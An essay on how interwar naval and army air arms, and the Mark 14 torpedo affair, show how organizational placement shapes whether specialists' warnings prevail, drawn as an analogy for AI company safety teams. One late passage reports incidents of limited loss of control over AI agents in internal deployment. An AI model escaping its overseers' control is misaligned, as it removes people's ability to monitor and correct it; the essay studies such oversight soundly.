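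The flyers lost their largest argument, over what would decide a war at sea. The navy's leaders repeatedly heard their case for giving the carrier the central role and overruled it. In a January 1925 report quoted in Time, a navy board under Admiral Edward Eberle called the battleship "the element of ultimate force in the fleet" and said everything else was there to help it. The board spent most of the report on battleships, though HistoryCentral notes that it also recommended building carriers up to the treaty limit. In December 1941, the navy's main plan for a war with Japan still centered on a clash of battleships. Even King, a qualified pilot, warned in 1939 guidance against using carriers for sustained strikes.

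These results closely match what the bureau had the power to decide. It could choose aircraft, and findings about aircraft usually changed what the navy bought. It could only advise on war plans, and its advice made little difference to the battleship's place in them. The bureau's authority may not fully explain this pattern, because the questions about war plans were also harder to answer. A test flight can show whether a plane carries a heavier torpedo, but only a war could settle whether carriers would beat battleships.

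Moffett may also have softened the case for carriers. In 1928 he told a House committee that aircraft were useful mainly in support of the traditional fleet, and mentioned carrier raids as a secondary benefit. Mayer reports that some historians think he was disguising a bolder view to avoid alarming the battleship admirals. If so, he still felt pressure to say what senior colleagues could accept, even though his bureau had a separate reporting line and budget. But he may simply have believed what he told the committee, as most naval officers did in 1928.

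Hone, Friedman and Mandeles argue, in Irwin's summary of their 1999 book, that the decision to keep building battleships was prudent in 1941, because Japan was building them too and the technical evidence did not clearly favor battleships or carriers. Van Tol adds that bombs in the 1920s could not sink large warships, and that torpedo planes had to fly almost suicidally close to ships armed with anti-aircraft guns. Edwards, who otherwise criticizes the battleship admirals, grants that they were right that carriers were weak in defense. Japan lost four carriers in a single day at Midway in June 1942.

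Irwin lists historians who are much harsher, including Waldo Heinrichs and William McBride. According to Irwin, these critics argue that the bureau was a home for exiles with little hope of becoming admirals, and that little was heard of Reeves after 1929. They are wrong about Reeves, who became commander in chief of the US Fleet in the mid-1930s. The resignation of Reeves's chief of staff, Eugene Wilson, is better evidence that officers could still see aviation as a career risk, since Wilson left the navy convinced that the Panama raid had ended his career.

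### Airships and fighters

A bureau that controls its own money and designs can also pursue its own mistakes. Moffett was enthusiastic about rigid airships, enormous craft with a metal skeleton and bags of helium inside, which were meant to scout the Pacific for the fleet. In September 1925 one of them, *Shenandoah*, broke up in a storm over Ohio, killing 14 men. Within weeks Moffett asked a presidential inquiry board for an airship base on the Pacific coast, as Time reported. The loss of *Shenandoah* led the navy to strengthen the frames of its next airships, but not to stop the program. In April 1933 *Akron* crashed off New Jersey, killing 73 of the 76 people aboard, including Moffett. Its sister ship *Macon* fell into the Pacific two years later, and the navy built no more rigid airships.

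The bureau used the same powers to give the navy both its carrier planes and its airships. An outside body with comparable expertise could have challenged the airships more easily, but the bureau had gathered most of the navy's aeronautical experts. The bureau's separation made its findings more likely to be followed, whether they were right or wrong.

By the 1930s the bureau could also be slow to accept findings from others. In 1936 Reeves, then commanding the fleet, wrote in capital letters that the fleet must have planes able to fight other planes. War games and exercises had convinced him that the existing fighters were useless for defense because they were hardly faster than the bombers they were supposed to shoot down. Hone and colleagues describe the bureau's first response as unenthusiastic. Commander Marc Mitscher, who headed its flight division, suggested removing one fighter squadron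 from each carrier until someone settled the argument, while keeping enough fighters on two ships to continue development. In March 1937 the bureau did ask companies for a fast twin-engine fighter, but it found their designs disappointing.

In July 1937, Captain Sidney Kraus, who headed the bureau's material branch, found much of the reason the navy's planes were too slow. The fleet insisted that planes land at no more than 65 miles per hour with the engine off, which ruled out the heavy, powerful designs that would have been fast enough. Kraus proposed testing landings with the engine running. Hone and colleagues have found no evidence that senior officers saw how far-reaching the idea was. The finding went effectively unheard, although Kraus worked in the unit that designed the navy's planes. However, he did not push the idea hard. He preferred a light single-engine fighter, and he knew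 that heavy planes landing under power might jump the barrier and hit the planes parked beyond it.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Bureau of Ordnance, which supplied the navy's guns and torpedoes, was placed much like the Bureau of Aeronautics. It reported to the secretary, and Hone and colleagues note that its officers also came from the fleet and returned to it and that it too ran a large government factory. If placement alone determined how an organization treats bad news, the two bureaus should have treated it the same way.

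From the first weeks of the Pacific war, American submarine captains reported that the Bureau of Ordnance's new Mark 14 torpedo was passing under enemy ships, exploding too early, or hitting without exploding. The bureau blamed poor aim and maintenance. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Western Australia, had a crew fire torpedoes through a fishing net, and the holes showed that they were running about 11 feet too deep. The bureau rejected the test as badly done. It conceded the fault in August, after Admiral Ernest King pressed it to run its own tests.

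Two more faults remained. In June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered submarines to switch off the magnetic device that was supposed to set off the torpedo beneath a ship. The next month the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a large tanker, and most hit it without exploding. Lockwood's staff then fired torpedoes at a Hawaiian cliff, recovered a dud and traced the failure to the firing pin. Submarines had a reliable torpedo by the autumn of 1943, almost two years after the first complaints.

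The captains' findings were correct and backed by physical evidence, yet the bureau overruled them for months at a time. Nimitz's order counts as "held back", but he was a fleet commander and did not need the bureau's permission to give it.

The contrast with aviation probably has two causes. First, the Bureau of Ordnance had seldom tested the Mark 14 with a live warhead, because torpedoes were expensive. Pilots flew the navy's planes every day, so the planes' faults were hard to miss. Second, ordnance officers had designed the torpedo and made it at their own station in Newport, so each complaint was about their own work. The Bureau of Aeronautics bought most of its planes from competing private companies and could blame a bad design on Grumman or Douglas. Inside the bureau, Moffett usually backed the planners, most of them combat flyers, against the engineers who wanted the final say on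 design.

The Bureau of Ordnance corresponds to the team that builds an AI model, and the submariners correspond to the safety team that evaluates it. The bureau's independence protected it from the submariners, who had found the problem. Readers of an organization chart learn little from seeing that a unit reports directly to the top unless they also know whose work the unit judges.

### Britain's Fleet Air Arm

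When Britain created the Royal Air Force (RAF) in 1918, most of the navy's experienced flyers moved to it with their aircraft. From 1924 the two services shared control of the ship-based squadrons, which became the Fleet Air Arm of the RAF. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, directed the squadrons at sea, and the Air Ministry supplied their planes and trained their pilots. An agreement that year allowed naval officers to fill up to 70% of the pilots' posts, but they had to hold an RAF rank alongside their naval one.

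| Part of placement | US Bureau of Aeronautics | British Fleet Air Arm, 1924-1937 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Secretary of the navy | Admiralty at sea, Air Ministry ashore |
| Careers | Naval officers; carrier commands reserved for flyers from 1926 | RAF officers in a service that favored bombers, or naval officers on attachment |
| Budget | Its own | Naval planes competed with RAF needs |
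| Access to information | Aircraft designers, ships and war games in one service | Aircraft under one ministry, ships under another |
| Decision right | Chose aircraft; advised on ships and war plans | Navy stated its needs; Air Ministry supplied the aircraft |

The Admiralty spent years trying to get its planes back from the RAF. In July 1937 Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister for coordination of defence, decided that ship-based aircraft should return to the navy, while land-based patrol planes would stay with the RAF. The handover was complete in May 1939, less than four months before Britain went to war. According to ibiblio, Britain put the RAF's coastal patrols under naval operational control in April 1941, after a year and a half of submarine attacks on its shipping.

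The effects on careers were severe. In the RAF, van Tol writes, promotion depended on belief in strategic bombing, and flyers who specialized in the sea did not usually rise quickly. In the navy, officers had better routes to senior rank than aviation. The officers who might have become a British Moffett or Reeves were now in the RAF, and the Royal Navy had no senior advocate for the carrier when it decided what to build.

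British naval aircraft suffered too, because the RAF had a limited budget and put bombers first. Lockhart (2018), in *Naval Aviation Development in World War II*, describes how the Fleet Air Arm went to war with adapted land fighters and with planes designed for several roles that did none of them well. By Edwards' figures, the US Navy had one attack aircraft for every 537 tons of carrier in 1941, while Britain had one for every 1,430 tons.

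Part of that gap came from how the two navies ran their flight decks. Reeves could overrule *Langley*'s pilots when they objected to a crowded deck. Naval Gazing argues that no British captain could have done the same, because the pilots could complain to their RAF superiors, and a captain with no particular expertise in aviation generally had to take their advice. British carriers therefore kept their decks clear and their air groups small, which was safer for pilots in peacetime but a disadvantage in war. People who want a separate safety unit predict that outside protection will give a warning more force. On this account, RAF backing did strengthen the pilots' objections, though that did not necessarily serve the navy as a whole.

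### Other explanations for Britain's decline

Much of the evidence for blaming the RAF comes from closely related work. Van Tol's article, for example, is based on a 1994 study by Hone, Mandeles and Friedman, so its agreement with their book adds little independent support. The article also gives several reasons to think Britain would have fallen behind even if the navy had kept its flyers.

Royal Navy officers came out of the First World War with a clear doctrine that aircraft should find the enemy fleet, help bring it to battle and direct long-range gunfire. Van Tol thinks the doctrine was so clear that it left little room for doubt. The navy had created a staff to study war only shortly before 1914, at the insistence of civilians, and its staff colleges never had the standing of the US Naval War College at Newport. American admirals started with similar ideas about aircraft, but they had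 war games and exercises that could change their minds. Britain also held exercises, but Irwin reports that the navy later pulped the records, so historians can only guess what it learned.

The navy, not the RAF, also required its fighters to carry a second crew member to navigate, which made them heavier and slower. Lockhart cites the wartime pilot Henry Adlam, who blamed choices like this on senior naval officers who had never been pilots. If Adlam is right, the 1918 transfer was still partly responsible, because it had removed the people who would have known better. The effects of doctrine and organizational placement are hard to separate here because each helped sustain the other.

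The design of British carriers raises a similar problem. In the late 1930s Britain began building carriers with armored hangars, whose weight left less room for planes. A navy with few planes and no easy way to replace them has good reason to protect them. But Naval Gazing also points out that Britain made the choice before it had radar for its carriers. Without radar, a carrier could not expect to launch fighters in time to meet fast bombers, so armor looked like the better defense. *Ark Royal*, the last British carrier before the armored ones, had a much larger air group under the same RAF supply system, so that system alone cannot explain the small groups that followed.

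Bad timing and a lack of money also held Britain back. Because it had started first, Britain entered the 1920s with four carriers built before anyone understood what sustained flying at sea required, and it could not afford to replace them. Van Tol doubts that the navy could have overcome this even with the right ideas about carriers, since the old ships limited which planes it could use and what it could learn from using them. The RAF made things worse by opposing any increase in the number of planes carriers could hold.

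Van Tol finds no compelling evidence that the United States would have built more carriers without the Washington treaty, given the political mood of the 1920s. The treaty may even have helped American naval aviation, because it left the US Navy with two unfinished battle cruisers that it could turn into large, fast carriers. Without the treaty, *Saratoga* would have joined the fleet as a battle cruiser, and spending on battleships might have left less money for planes.

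Japan's navy also kept its flyers, gave them their own department in 1927 and had excellent carrier planes by 1940. In 1941 it put its main carriers under a single air commander, a step that Edwards says the US Navy did not match until 1943. The American and Japanese navies both overtook the British navy, which had given up its flyers. Three navies are too few to prove a rule, but they make it harder to attribute Britain's decline entirely to its old ships.

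The 1918 merger probably harmed British naval aviation mainly through its effects on officers' careers and expertise, and the navy's doctrine and aging carriers added to the harm, though nobody can say how much each contributed. The years after 1939 fit this reading, because the Admiralty had its squadrons back but its officers still lacked the 20 years of experience they had missed. The Royal Navy could learn quickly in combat. By the winter of 1940 it was using radar and specially trained officers aboard ship to direct its fighters, a method the US Navy copied in 1941. But Lockhart finds it still learning to operate several carriers together well into the war. The design and production of its aircraft took even longer to recover. In a January 1945 raid on oil facilities in Sumatra, according to Hone and colleagues, only 12 of the 124 planes that took off from British carriers were British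 designs built in Britain.

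## The Army Air Corps, 1926-1943

The US Army and Navy both kept their own flyers after the First World War. The Navy's flyers had a bureau with its own money and the right to choose aircraft, but the Army's had neither, because the General Staff, the senior officers who planned for the whole Army, controlled what they could buy.

At their school, the Army's flyers developed the doctrine that bombers flying in formation by day, without fighter escort, could cripple an enemy by destroying a few vital industries. In this case, the doctrine corresponds to a safety team's finding. In the 1930s the General Staff refused most of the bombers the doctrine called for. In 1941 the flyers gained enough authority to build a war plan on it, and in 1943 German fighters showed that one of its main assumptions was false.

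### Mitchell's campaign and the Air Corps Act

General Billy Mitchell became assistant chief of the Army Air Service in 1919. His campaign for an independent air force had alarmed the navy into creating its own bureau. *The Paradoxical Paradigm* (Ivy, 1997) describes how Mitchell took over a joint test of bombs against obsolete warships in 1921. The navy had meant to keep the results private, but Mitchell used them to tell the public that the airplane had made the battleship obsolete. Mitchell's superior, General Charles Menoher, could not control him and lost his own post that year.

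In September 1925, after the airship *Shenandoah* broke up over Ohio, Mitchell accused the War and Navy departments of criminal negligence and "almost treasonable administration" of the country's defense. A court-martial convicted him in December and suspended him from rank and pay for five years. He resigned early in 1926.

Ivy holds Mitchell chiefly responsible for the lack of a separate American air force between the wars, which seems too harsh. Menoher's successor, General Mason Patrick, was an Army engineer with 35 years' service and none of Mitchell's taste for publicity. In 1925 Patrick also argued for a single air commander, equal in standing to the land and sea commanders, and he did not get one either.

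Congress instead passed the Air Corps Act in July 1926, which renamed the Air Service the Air Corps and added an assistant secretary of war for aviation. Ivy writes that the act put the corps directly under the secretary of war. *The Development of Air Doctrine in the Army Air Arm, 1917-1941* (Greer, 1955) shows in detail that, in practice, the General Staff kept control of aircraft purchases.

Mitchell's ideas survived his court-martial at the Air Corps' school, which the rest of the Army had little reason to visit. According to *History of the Air Corps Tactical School, 1920-1940* (Finney, 1955), instructors there could no longer endorse Mitchell openly, but two of his former aides, Kenneth Walker and Robert Olds, taught the school's courses on bombing.

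### A branch with its own chief and its own school

The Air Corps was a branch of the Army, like the infantry or the artillery, and its chief worked under the Army's chief of staff. Its officers spent their careers largely among other flyers, whereas naval aviators kept returning to the fleet. The War Department decided, on the General Staff's advice, how much of the Army's money to spend on aircraft and which types to buy. The Air Corps could recommend a bomber but could not order one. It knew its own planes well but knew much less about the foreign industries it hoped to bomb.

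The Air Corps Tactical School moved from Virginia to Maxwell Field, Alabama, in 1931. Its official purpose was to train officers for senior staff posts. Finney explains that the corps also worked out its doctrine there, because the chief's office had little time to think about how aircraft might change war. Army leaders, however, had wanted the school to teach officers how to support ground troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Tactical School* (2003).

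On March 1, 1935, the Army gathered its combat aircraft into one striking force, the General Headquarters Air Force, under General Frank Andrews. Flyers had asked for such a force since the early 1920s, but the Army split the authority over it. Andrews trained and commanded the squadrons and reported to the chief of staff. The chief of the Air Corps, who ranked equally with Andrews, kept control of supply and individual training. The Army's regional commanders ran the bases.

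Under this arrangement, the General Staff heard from two air leaders who did not always agree. In June 1937 Andrews urged the War Department to buy only four-engine bombers. General Oscar Westover, then chief of the Air Corps, declined to support him and suggested waiting for a study. A year earlier, Westover had told the Tactical School's graduates that initiative applied unintelligently could make an officer look disloyal.

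### How the school reached its doctrine

In the early 1920s the school taught that fighters, then called pursuit planes, were the most important part of an air force, because armies and bombers needed control of the sky to operate safely. By 1930 it put bombing first. Instructors had already argued in a 1926 textbook that aircraft could strike an enemy's vital points directly and spare both sides a long war of attrition. They also wrote that an air attack was virtually impossible to stop once the planes had taken off, so the way to beat an enemy air force was to bomb it on the ground.

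The next question was what to bomb. In 1933 Major Donald Wilson, who had worked for American railroads, reasoned that the loss of a few vital links would stop a whole railroad, and that other industries might have similar weak points. A shortage in the aircraft industry seemed to confirm this. Only one firm made a specialized spring for adjustable propellers, and the lack of it held up much of the country's aircraft production. Instructors began looking for such weak points in transport, steel and electric power.

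Historians usually call this the industrial web theory. From Balloons to Drones' *The Strategic Triangle* argues that the school's thinking was broader because it tried, though with critical flaws, to connect factory damage with effects on the armed forces and the population.

The school then came to prefer daylight because its targets were small, and a crew had to see a particular power station to hit it. Until about 1930 the school had recommended night attacks for deep raids, but by 1932 it had committed itself to bombing by day, from high altitude to avoid anti-aircraft guns. In 1933 the Army ordered new bombsights that were expected to be accurate enough.

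Flying by day exposed the bombers to enemy fighters, and no American fighter could go with them to a distant target. In 1930 the school still taught that bombers facing fighters needed an escort. Bombers almost as fast as the fighters of the day then appeared, followed in 1935 by the four-engine B-17, which outperformed any known fighter. Walker told students that a determined air attack was "most difficult, if not impossible to stop". Gunners in a tight formation were expected to protect one another's planes.

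Finney says the instructors could not imagine a fighter with a bomber's range, so they made "a virtue of necessity" and concluded that bombers could do without an escort. The rest of the doctrine depended on this conclusion. If fighters could shoot down large numbers of bombers in daylight, the Air Corps would have to fly at night, when it could not find the small targets that made the plan attractive.

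### The evidence behind it

The instructors had very little direct evidence. In 1918 Mitchell had commanded 1,481 Allied aircraft in the battle of Saint-Mihiel, but those planes were helping an army advance, and no American force had tried to paralyze a country's industry. Foreign data was hard to obtain, so the instructors based their target studies on factories and power systems in the United States and assumed that any other industrial country would be much the same. They knew the work required economists but had no money to hire them.

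Their best evidence that bombers could get through came from exercises. In 1933 Colonel Henry "Hap" Arnold, who later commanded the Army's entire air arm, pitted P-26 fighters against B-12 bombers on the Pacific coast. He concluded that existing fighters were inadequate against modern bombers by day and useless at night. Westover doubted that fighters could ever operate safely at the speeds needed to catch bombers.

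These exercises could not show whether a formation's guns would keep fighters away. Haywood Hansell, one of the instructors, later admitted that the bombers of the time had no power-driven turrets, no heavy machine guns and no accurate gunners. The instructors also knew nothing of radar, which would soon let defenders locate the bombers. Hansell thought the doctrine would not have developed if they had known, and wrote, "Our ignorance of radar was surely an asset in this phase." Greer thinks they would more likely have kept strategic bombing and added an escort, which would also have changed the doctrine that the Army took to war.

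### Chennault's objections

When the Air Corps sent Arnold's report on the 1933 exercises to the school for comment, Captain Claire Chennault, who taught fighter tactics there from 1931 to 1936, returned an eight-page, line-by-line criticism. He wrote that the P-26 was inferior to the latest foreign fighters, while the B-12 was the newest and finest bomber in the world. A contest between the two showed little about what a good fighter could do. Chennault also charged that the organizers of such exercises rigged them by placing arbitrary restrictions on the fighters.

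Chennault had his own evidence from exercises at Fort Knox the same year, in which observers on the ground reported approaching bombers to a control center and fighters intercepted them. He concluded that fighters could stop bombers if they had timely warning and enough room, and that bombers flying deep into enemy territory needed friendly fighters to prevent heavy losses.

The Air Corps let Chennault write the school's fighter textbook and sit on the board that recommended new fighters. By the end of 1936 that board had obtained two much better ones, the P-35 and P-36. Greer suggests that Chennault's combative manner and his habit of arguing from the battles of 1918 lost him support. But the officers who favored bombers ran the Air Corps and could ignore his objection to their main assumption, and Greer writes that they did. Chennault left the school in poor health, retired in 1937 and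 went to China, where he put his methods into practice.

In 1933 the school's own commandant, Colonel John Curry, also pointed out that it was hard to say how much fighter opposition a formation could withstand. As late as 1939 an unidentified reviewer of a paper by Wilson wrote that he disagreed with the school's view that escorts were impracticable.

Lewis (2026) argues in *Learning to Fly* that what the Army learned about aviation never spread beyond a small group of advocates. Lewis thinks this happened mainly because the Army left innovation to those advocates instead of spreading it among its ordinary units, and treats the Army's resistance to aviation, including Mitchell's court-martial, as a consequence. The same isolation also protected the advocates, because the Tactical School mostly had to persuade other airmen. Naval aviators, by contrast, had to persuade captains and admirals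 who did not fly and who had plenty of chances to see a plan fail in the annual fleet exercises.

### The General Staff says no

Between October 1935 and June 1939, the Air Corps asked for 206 B-17 bombers and 11 of the larger B-15s. By the time war began in Europe in September 1939, it had received 14 four-engine planes. On the scale used for these cases, the General Staff had overruled the Air Corps.

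The staff preferred two-engine bombers for reasons of policy and cost. National policy was to defend the American coast, and nobody had approved a plan to bomb another country's homeland. In June 1936 General George Spalding, who handled supply for the staff, submitted a study in which he found no foreseeable mission for the B-17. He recommended the two-engine B-18, which had a range of 1,200 miles against the B-17's 2,000. In 1938 Colonel A. R. Chaffee calculated that the approved air program allowed about $350,000 per bomber, while the latest four-engine design would cost over $1 million.

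General Stanley Embick, the deputy chief of staff, added that nobody had proved large planes superior to smaller ones, and that the Army might end up with a few big, vulnerable aircraft. In June 1938 he had the question sent to a joint board of the Army and Navy, probably expecting the Navy to take his side. The board saw no need for anything larger than the B-17. The General Staff then went beyond the board's advice and cut every four-engine bomber from the next year's purchases.

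The airmen had not been candid about why they wanted these planes. They told the General Staff that big bombers were for defending the coast, and Andrews called any other purpose "utterly absurd". Yet in January 1935 Major Carl Spaatz, in the chief's office, had described long-range bombers as a means of attacking enemy homelands, and the school's instructors were teaching students how to carry out such attacks. The staff suspected this, but because the public argument was about coastal defense, they hardly examined the school's real doctrine, and the school did not have to defend it. In 1938 the War Department reminded the school's commandant that its textbooks were not official doctrine, which gave outsiders even less reason to review them.

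Because of Andrews's persistence, the Army gave him a minor post when his command ended in 1939 and let him revert to his permanent rank of colonel. His chief of staff, Hugh Knerr, retired on grounds of ill health. Both returned to senior posts during the war.

This record counts against the prediction that a separate unit will get results even if it can only advise. The Air Corps had its own chief, its own school and, from 1935, its own combat command, yet its superiors turned down the same request year after year. A supporter of separation could fairly reply that the corps was never separate enough, because the staff that controlled its funding also had to equip the infantry.

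The General Staff had good reason to worry about air support for ground troops. In the 1920s the school was interested in planes designed to attack enemy soldiers and supply lines, but it neglected them once the fast bomber appeared. By 1935 the instructors taught that the air force would help an army most by first defeating the enemy's air force. They wanted it to attack targets within range of friendly artillery only in unusual situations.

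Observation planes, which scouted for the army, were also neglected. Colonel Robert Goolrick returned to observation work after nine or ten years away and reported in 1941 that its theories and equipment had barely changed. Although the staff could refuse to buy bombers, it could not make the school take an interest in infantry support.

### From the classroom to the war plan

The General Staff's opposition gave way in the autumn of 1938, after Germany used the threat of its air force to help gain part of Czechoslovakia at Munich. President Franklin Roosevelt decided that aircraft were the weapons most likely to influence Hitler and asked for production of 10,000 a year. By November General George Marshall, Embick's successor, was urging the purchase of as many B-17s as possible. The president had overruled the staff, mainly for diplomatic reasons, without the Tactical School's arguments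 having persuaded it.

The airmen now had the money they wanted and much new evidence against flying bombers without escorts. In November 1939 Arnold, now chief of the Air Corps, called the belief that fighters could not shoot down bombers in formation wholly untenable. A conference of fighter pilots estimated that day bombers might lose half their number. On December 26 Major Harold George, who had helped create the doctrine, wrote in capital letters that American bombers could not defend themselves against American fighters. Britain had already shifted toward bombing at night, and its wartime losses strengthened that preference.

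The warning reached the head of the Air Corps more than three years before it mattered, and he agreed with it, but he did not propose giving up daylight bombing. Air leaders asked for more guns, armor and gunnery training. They blamed Germany's failure over Britain in 1940 on German mistakes, such as sending too few bombers and choosing the wrong targets, and they blamed the poor results of British-flown B-17s on bad tactics and training. Some of these criticisms may have been correct, but none showed that an American formation would survive. Greer calls the episode "a striking illustration of the momentum of an idea".

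In June 1941 the War Department created the Army Air Forces, with Arnold in command and an air staff of its own. That August its new Air War Plans Division wrote AWPD-1, the air part of the Army's reply to Roosevelt, who had asked what it would take to defeat the country's likely enemies. George led the work with Walker, Hansell and Laurence Kuter. All four had taught at the Tactical School. They selected 154 targets in Germany, including 50 in the electric power system, 47 in transport and 27 oil plants. They asked for an escort plane, but they imagined a large one with several crew members. An earlier multi-seat fighter, the Bell XFM-1, had already disappointed. Greer found no sign of a serious prewar effort to extend the range of single-seat fighters.

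This time the Army followed the doctrine. Roosevelt would have bought bombers without it, but the Army would probably have used them differently. In October 1938 the General Staff still held that infantry divisions won battles and that the Air Corps should plan to support them. Britain, which faced the same enemy and had its own heavy bombers, chose to fly them at night.

### Regensburg and Schweinfurt

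Schweinfurt, a town in Bavaria, made roughly half of Germany's ball bearings, which went into almost every machine with moving parts. It was the kind of target Wilson had described ten years earlier. On August 17, 1943, the Eighth Air Force, the American bomber force in England, attacked Schweinfurt and an aircraft factory at Regensburg. The escorting fighters had to turn back near the German border. The bombers returned to Schweinfurt on October 14.

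| Raid | Bombers sent | Bombers lost | Share lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Regensburg, August 17 | 146 | 24 | 16% |
| Schweinfurt, August 17 | 230 | 36 | 16% |
| Schweinfurt, October 14 | 291 | 60 | 21% |

These figures leave out bombers that got home too badly damaged to fly again. Each B-17 carried about ten men, who had to complete 25 missions before going home. If every mission had cost 16% of the force, a crew's chance of finishing would have been:

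0.84^25 ≈ 0.013, or about 1 in 78

Most missions were much less dangerous, but the calculation shows why the Eighth Air Force could not fly such raids regularly. Pfeffer writes that crews and commanders recognized they could not sustain these losses.

The raids also cast doubt on the school's theory of targets. They damaged the factories, but Germany drew on stocks, bought bearings abroad and moved machinery elsewhere. An official American survey after the war found no measurable effect on essential war production. The Eighth Air Force might have done more damage by returning quickly and often, as the school's theory required, but its losses were too heavy for that.

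After October the Eighth Air Force stopped sending bombers deep into Germany without escorts. Bad weather would have canceled some raids anyway, but the timing of the raids' return suggests that losses were the main reason for the pause. Large deep raids resumed in February 1944, when the P-51 Mustang, a single-seat fighter that carried extra fuel in tanks it could drop, was becoming more available. By March P-51s were escorting bombers to Berlin. Hermann Göring, who had commanded the German air force, said after the war that the American air offensive would never have succeeded without them. Lesher's *The Evolution of Long-Range Escort Doctrine in World War II* traces the original mistake to the planners' belief that the B-17 was invincible.

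### Shut out of decisions, shielded from criticism

The airmen had two separate problems. In the 1930s the General Staff shut them out of decisions about what the Army bought and what its air arm was for. They were also shielded from criticism, because no one who doubted that bombers could defend themselves could make them test the claim or answer the objection. The reforms of 1941 largely solved the first problem but did not address the second. Four former instructors could then turn the doctrine they had taught in Alabama, where it had done little harm, into a war plan. Hundreds of men died in a single afternoon carrying it out.

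The first problem had made the second worse. An air force with 14 four-engine bombers could not hold realistic exercises with large formations, and Greer says the shortage severely handicapped training and tactics. The General Staff's hostility also gave airmen a reason to stick together. They may have found it easy to dismiss Embick's remark about vulnerable planes because he was trying to take the planes away. Chennault was harder to dismiss on those grounds because he also wanted a stronger air force.

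Defenders of the Air Corps make a strong case that its partial autonomy saved the heavy bomber. General John Pershing, who had commanded American forces in France, held that an air force could not win a war alone, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that most senior officers agreed. In 1936 Spalding wanted to cancel the B-19, an experimental long-range bomber whose construction later helped engineers design the B-29. The staff let the project go ahead only because an Army officer had already given the manufacturer his word.

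In August 1938 the staff also barred research spending on four-engine planes, but relented in October after Westover protested. A large bomber took years to develop, so if the airmen had stopped asking for one in 1936, Roosevelt could not have had one ready in 1941. In *Strategic Bombardment*, Berry credits American success in the war to the combination of the school's doctrine, its ideas about targets and the B-17. Berry was an Air Force officer, and Greer and Finney wrote official Air Force histories, so some of this praise comes from the institution the school helped create. But the purchase records support the claim that the Army would have left the bomber program badly short of money.

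Escort fighters also had real limits. Carrying enough fuel for a long flight makes a fighter heavier, so it climbs and turns less well in combat. The P-26 of 1933 had a range of only 360 miles. Finney adds that money was short and that most airmen believed a long-range fighter would be too clumsy to fight. Pfeffer rejects the charge that ignorance or hubris blinded the planners.

That defense works better for 1933 than for 1939. The P-36 arrived only three years after the P-26 and could fly about 1,000 miles. The engineering obstacle was therefore shrinking even as the school grew more confident in unescorted bombers. By the end of 1939 Arnold, George and the fighter pilots all knew the bombers were vulnerable, but the Air Corps still pursued the wrong kind of escort. The P-51 began in 1940 as a fighter for the British and became an effective high-altitude escort only after receiving a British-designed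 engine.

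## How far an air arm can stand in for a safety team

The history of military aviation is a guide to AI companies only if flyers and AI safety staff are alike in the ways that matter. The argument that they are has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Air arms and AI safety teams are both specialist minorities inside a larger organization.
2. Both produce findings that threaten the organization's main plans.
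3. Placement affected which of the air arms' findings prevailed.
4. Placement should therefore affect which of a safety team's findings prevail.

Flyers and safety staff are both minorities that depend on others for money and permission. But a naval aviator's work differed from a battleship captain's much more than a safety researcher's differs from a model builder's. Many safety researchers have the same training as the builders and could do their jobs. This makes their warnings easier for builders to understand, but it also means that frustrated safety researchers can easily move into better-rewarded work.

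Advocates of the carrier wanted the navy to build a different fleet over many years, whereas a safety finding may threaten a launch only days away. The closest military parallels to such a finding are Claire Chennault's warning about unescorted bombers and the submarine captains' complaints about their torpedoes.

The best evidence that placement mattered is the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, which usually prevailed in decisions about aircraft but rarely in those about war plans. This is stronger evidence for the importance of decision rights than of reporting lines. Lewis instead credits the navy's spreading of knowledge about aircraft across the fleet, whereas the Army and the Royal Air Force kept it inside a central program. Lewis applies the same lesson to AI. If Lewis is right, moving a safety team up the organization chart achieves little unless the rest of the company learns what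 the team knows.

Lewis's labels are debatable, because the Bureau of Aeronautics was a central office with its own budget. Lewis is also explaining how a service adopts a new capability, and a navy whose officers understand aircraft will probably make more use of them. But an AI company whose engineers all understand biological risk might still release its model because a rival is about to release one.

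### New weapons and delayed launches

An air arm offers something its parent organization may want. Even admirals who believed in battleships needed planes for scouting, and President Roosevelt ordered bombers in 1938 without accepting the Air Corps' doctrine. A safety team mostly offers delays or restrictions. The people it protects usually don't know they were in danger, so they don't campaign for it as Billy Mitchell's supporters did for air power. But a hospital may refuse to buy a model that lacks good safeguards, and the sales department then has a reason to want them.

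Success also opened up senior posts for flyers, because a navy with more planes needed more people to command squadrons and carriers. When a safety team wins its argument, the only result may be that a launch does not happen, which creates no new posts. A company can still promote people who deliver unwelcome findings, but it has to do so deliberately.

Flyers could learn quickly from exercises whether a carrier's planes could reach the Panama Canal, and the war eventually tested their larger claims. But suppose Larkfield, the invented company, holds back a model that would have helped someone start an epidemic. The epidemic never happens, and people inside the company can't distinguish the decision from a needless delay. Managers who see the delays at every launch but never the harm they prevent may come to trust the safety team less, even if it is always right.

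AI companies now get more feedback than this example suggests. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that the first series of real-world incidents involving a limited loss of control over AI systems occurred in 2026. All of the incidents began in internal deployment, and together they involved all the leading companies. Tens of thousands of AI agents work inside these companies at any time, so staff have many chances to see small failures. These failures help test a company's monitoring, but they reveal little about a danger that might appear only once, such as an AI helping someone with a biological weapon.

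*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that AI companies publish a register of their decisions for every release, which they could do without anyone's permission. If the register recorded what a company planned before a finding and what it changed afterward, it would help outsiders judge whether the finding determined the company's decision, though it could not prove that the company had avoided a disaster.

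The other large difference is time. Even after 15 years, the navy's promotion path for flyers had produced few admirals. AI companies release models every few months, so a reform that works through promotion may take effect long after the models it was meant to control are obsolete. A company can take just a day to change a safety team's budget or its right to stop a release. Frequent releases also give companies more decisions to learn from. A company that launches six models a year makes 12 release decisions in two years, while the US Navy needed 12 years to hold that many annual fleet exercises.

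Two lessons from the air arms still apply despite these differences. A body's decision rights are a better guide to its influence than its place on the organization chart, and a body that no outsider can challenge will protect its own mistakes. Both lessons hold even for a body that has no weapon to offer and can't wait decades. The navy's promotion path is much harder to copy. The Bureau of Aeronautics' success is also weak evidence that a separate safety unit would succeed, since the bureau supplied something the navy already partly wanted. Organizations whose specialists were responsible for preventing harm provide a closer test.

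### NASA's safety staff and the loss of *Columbia*

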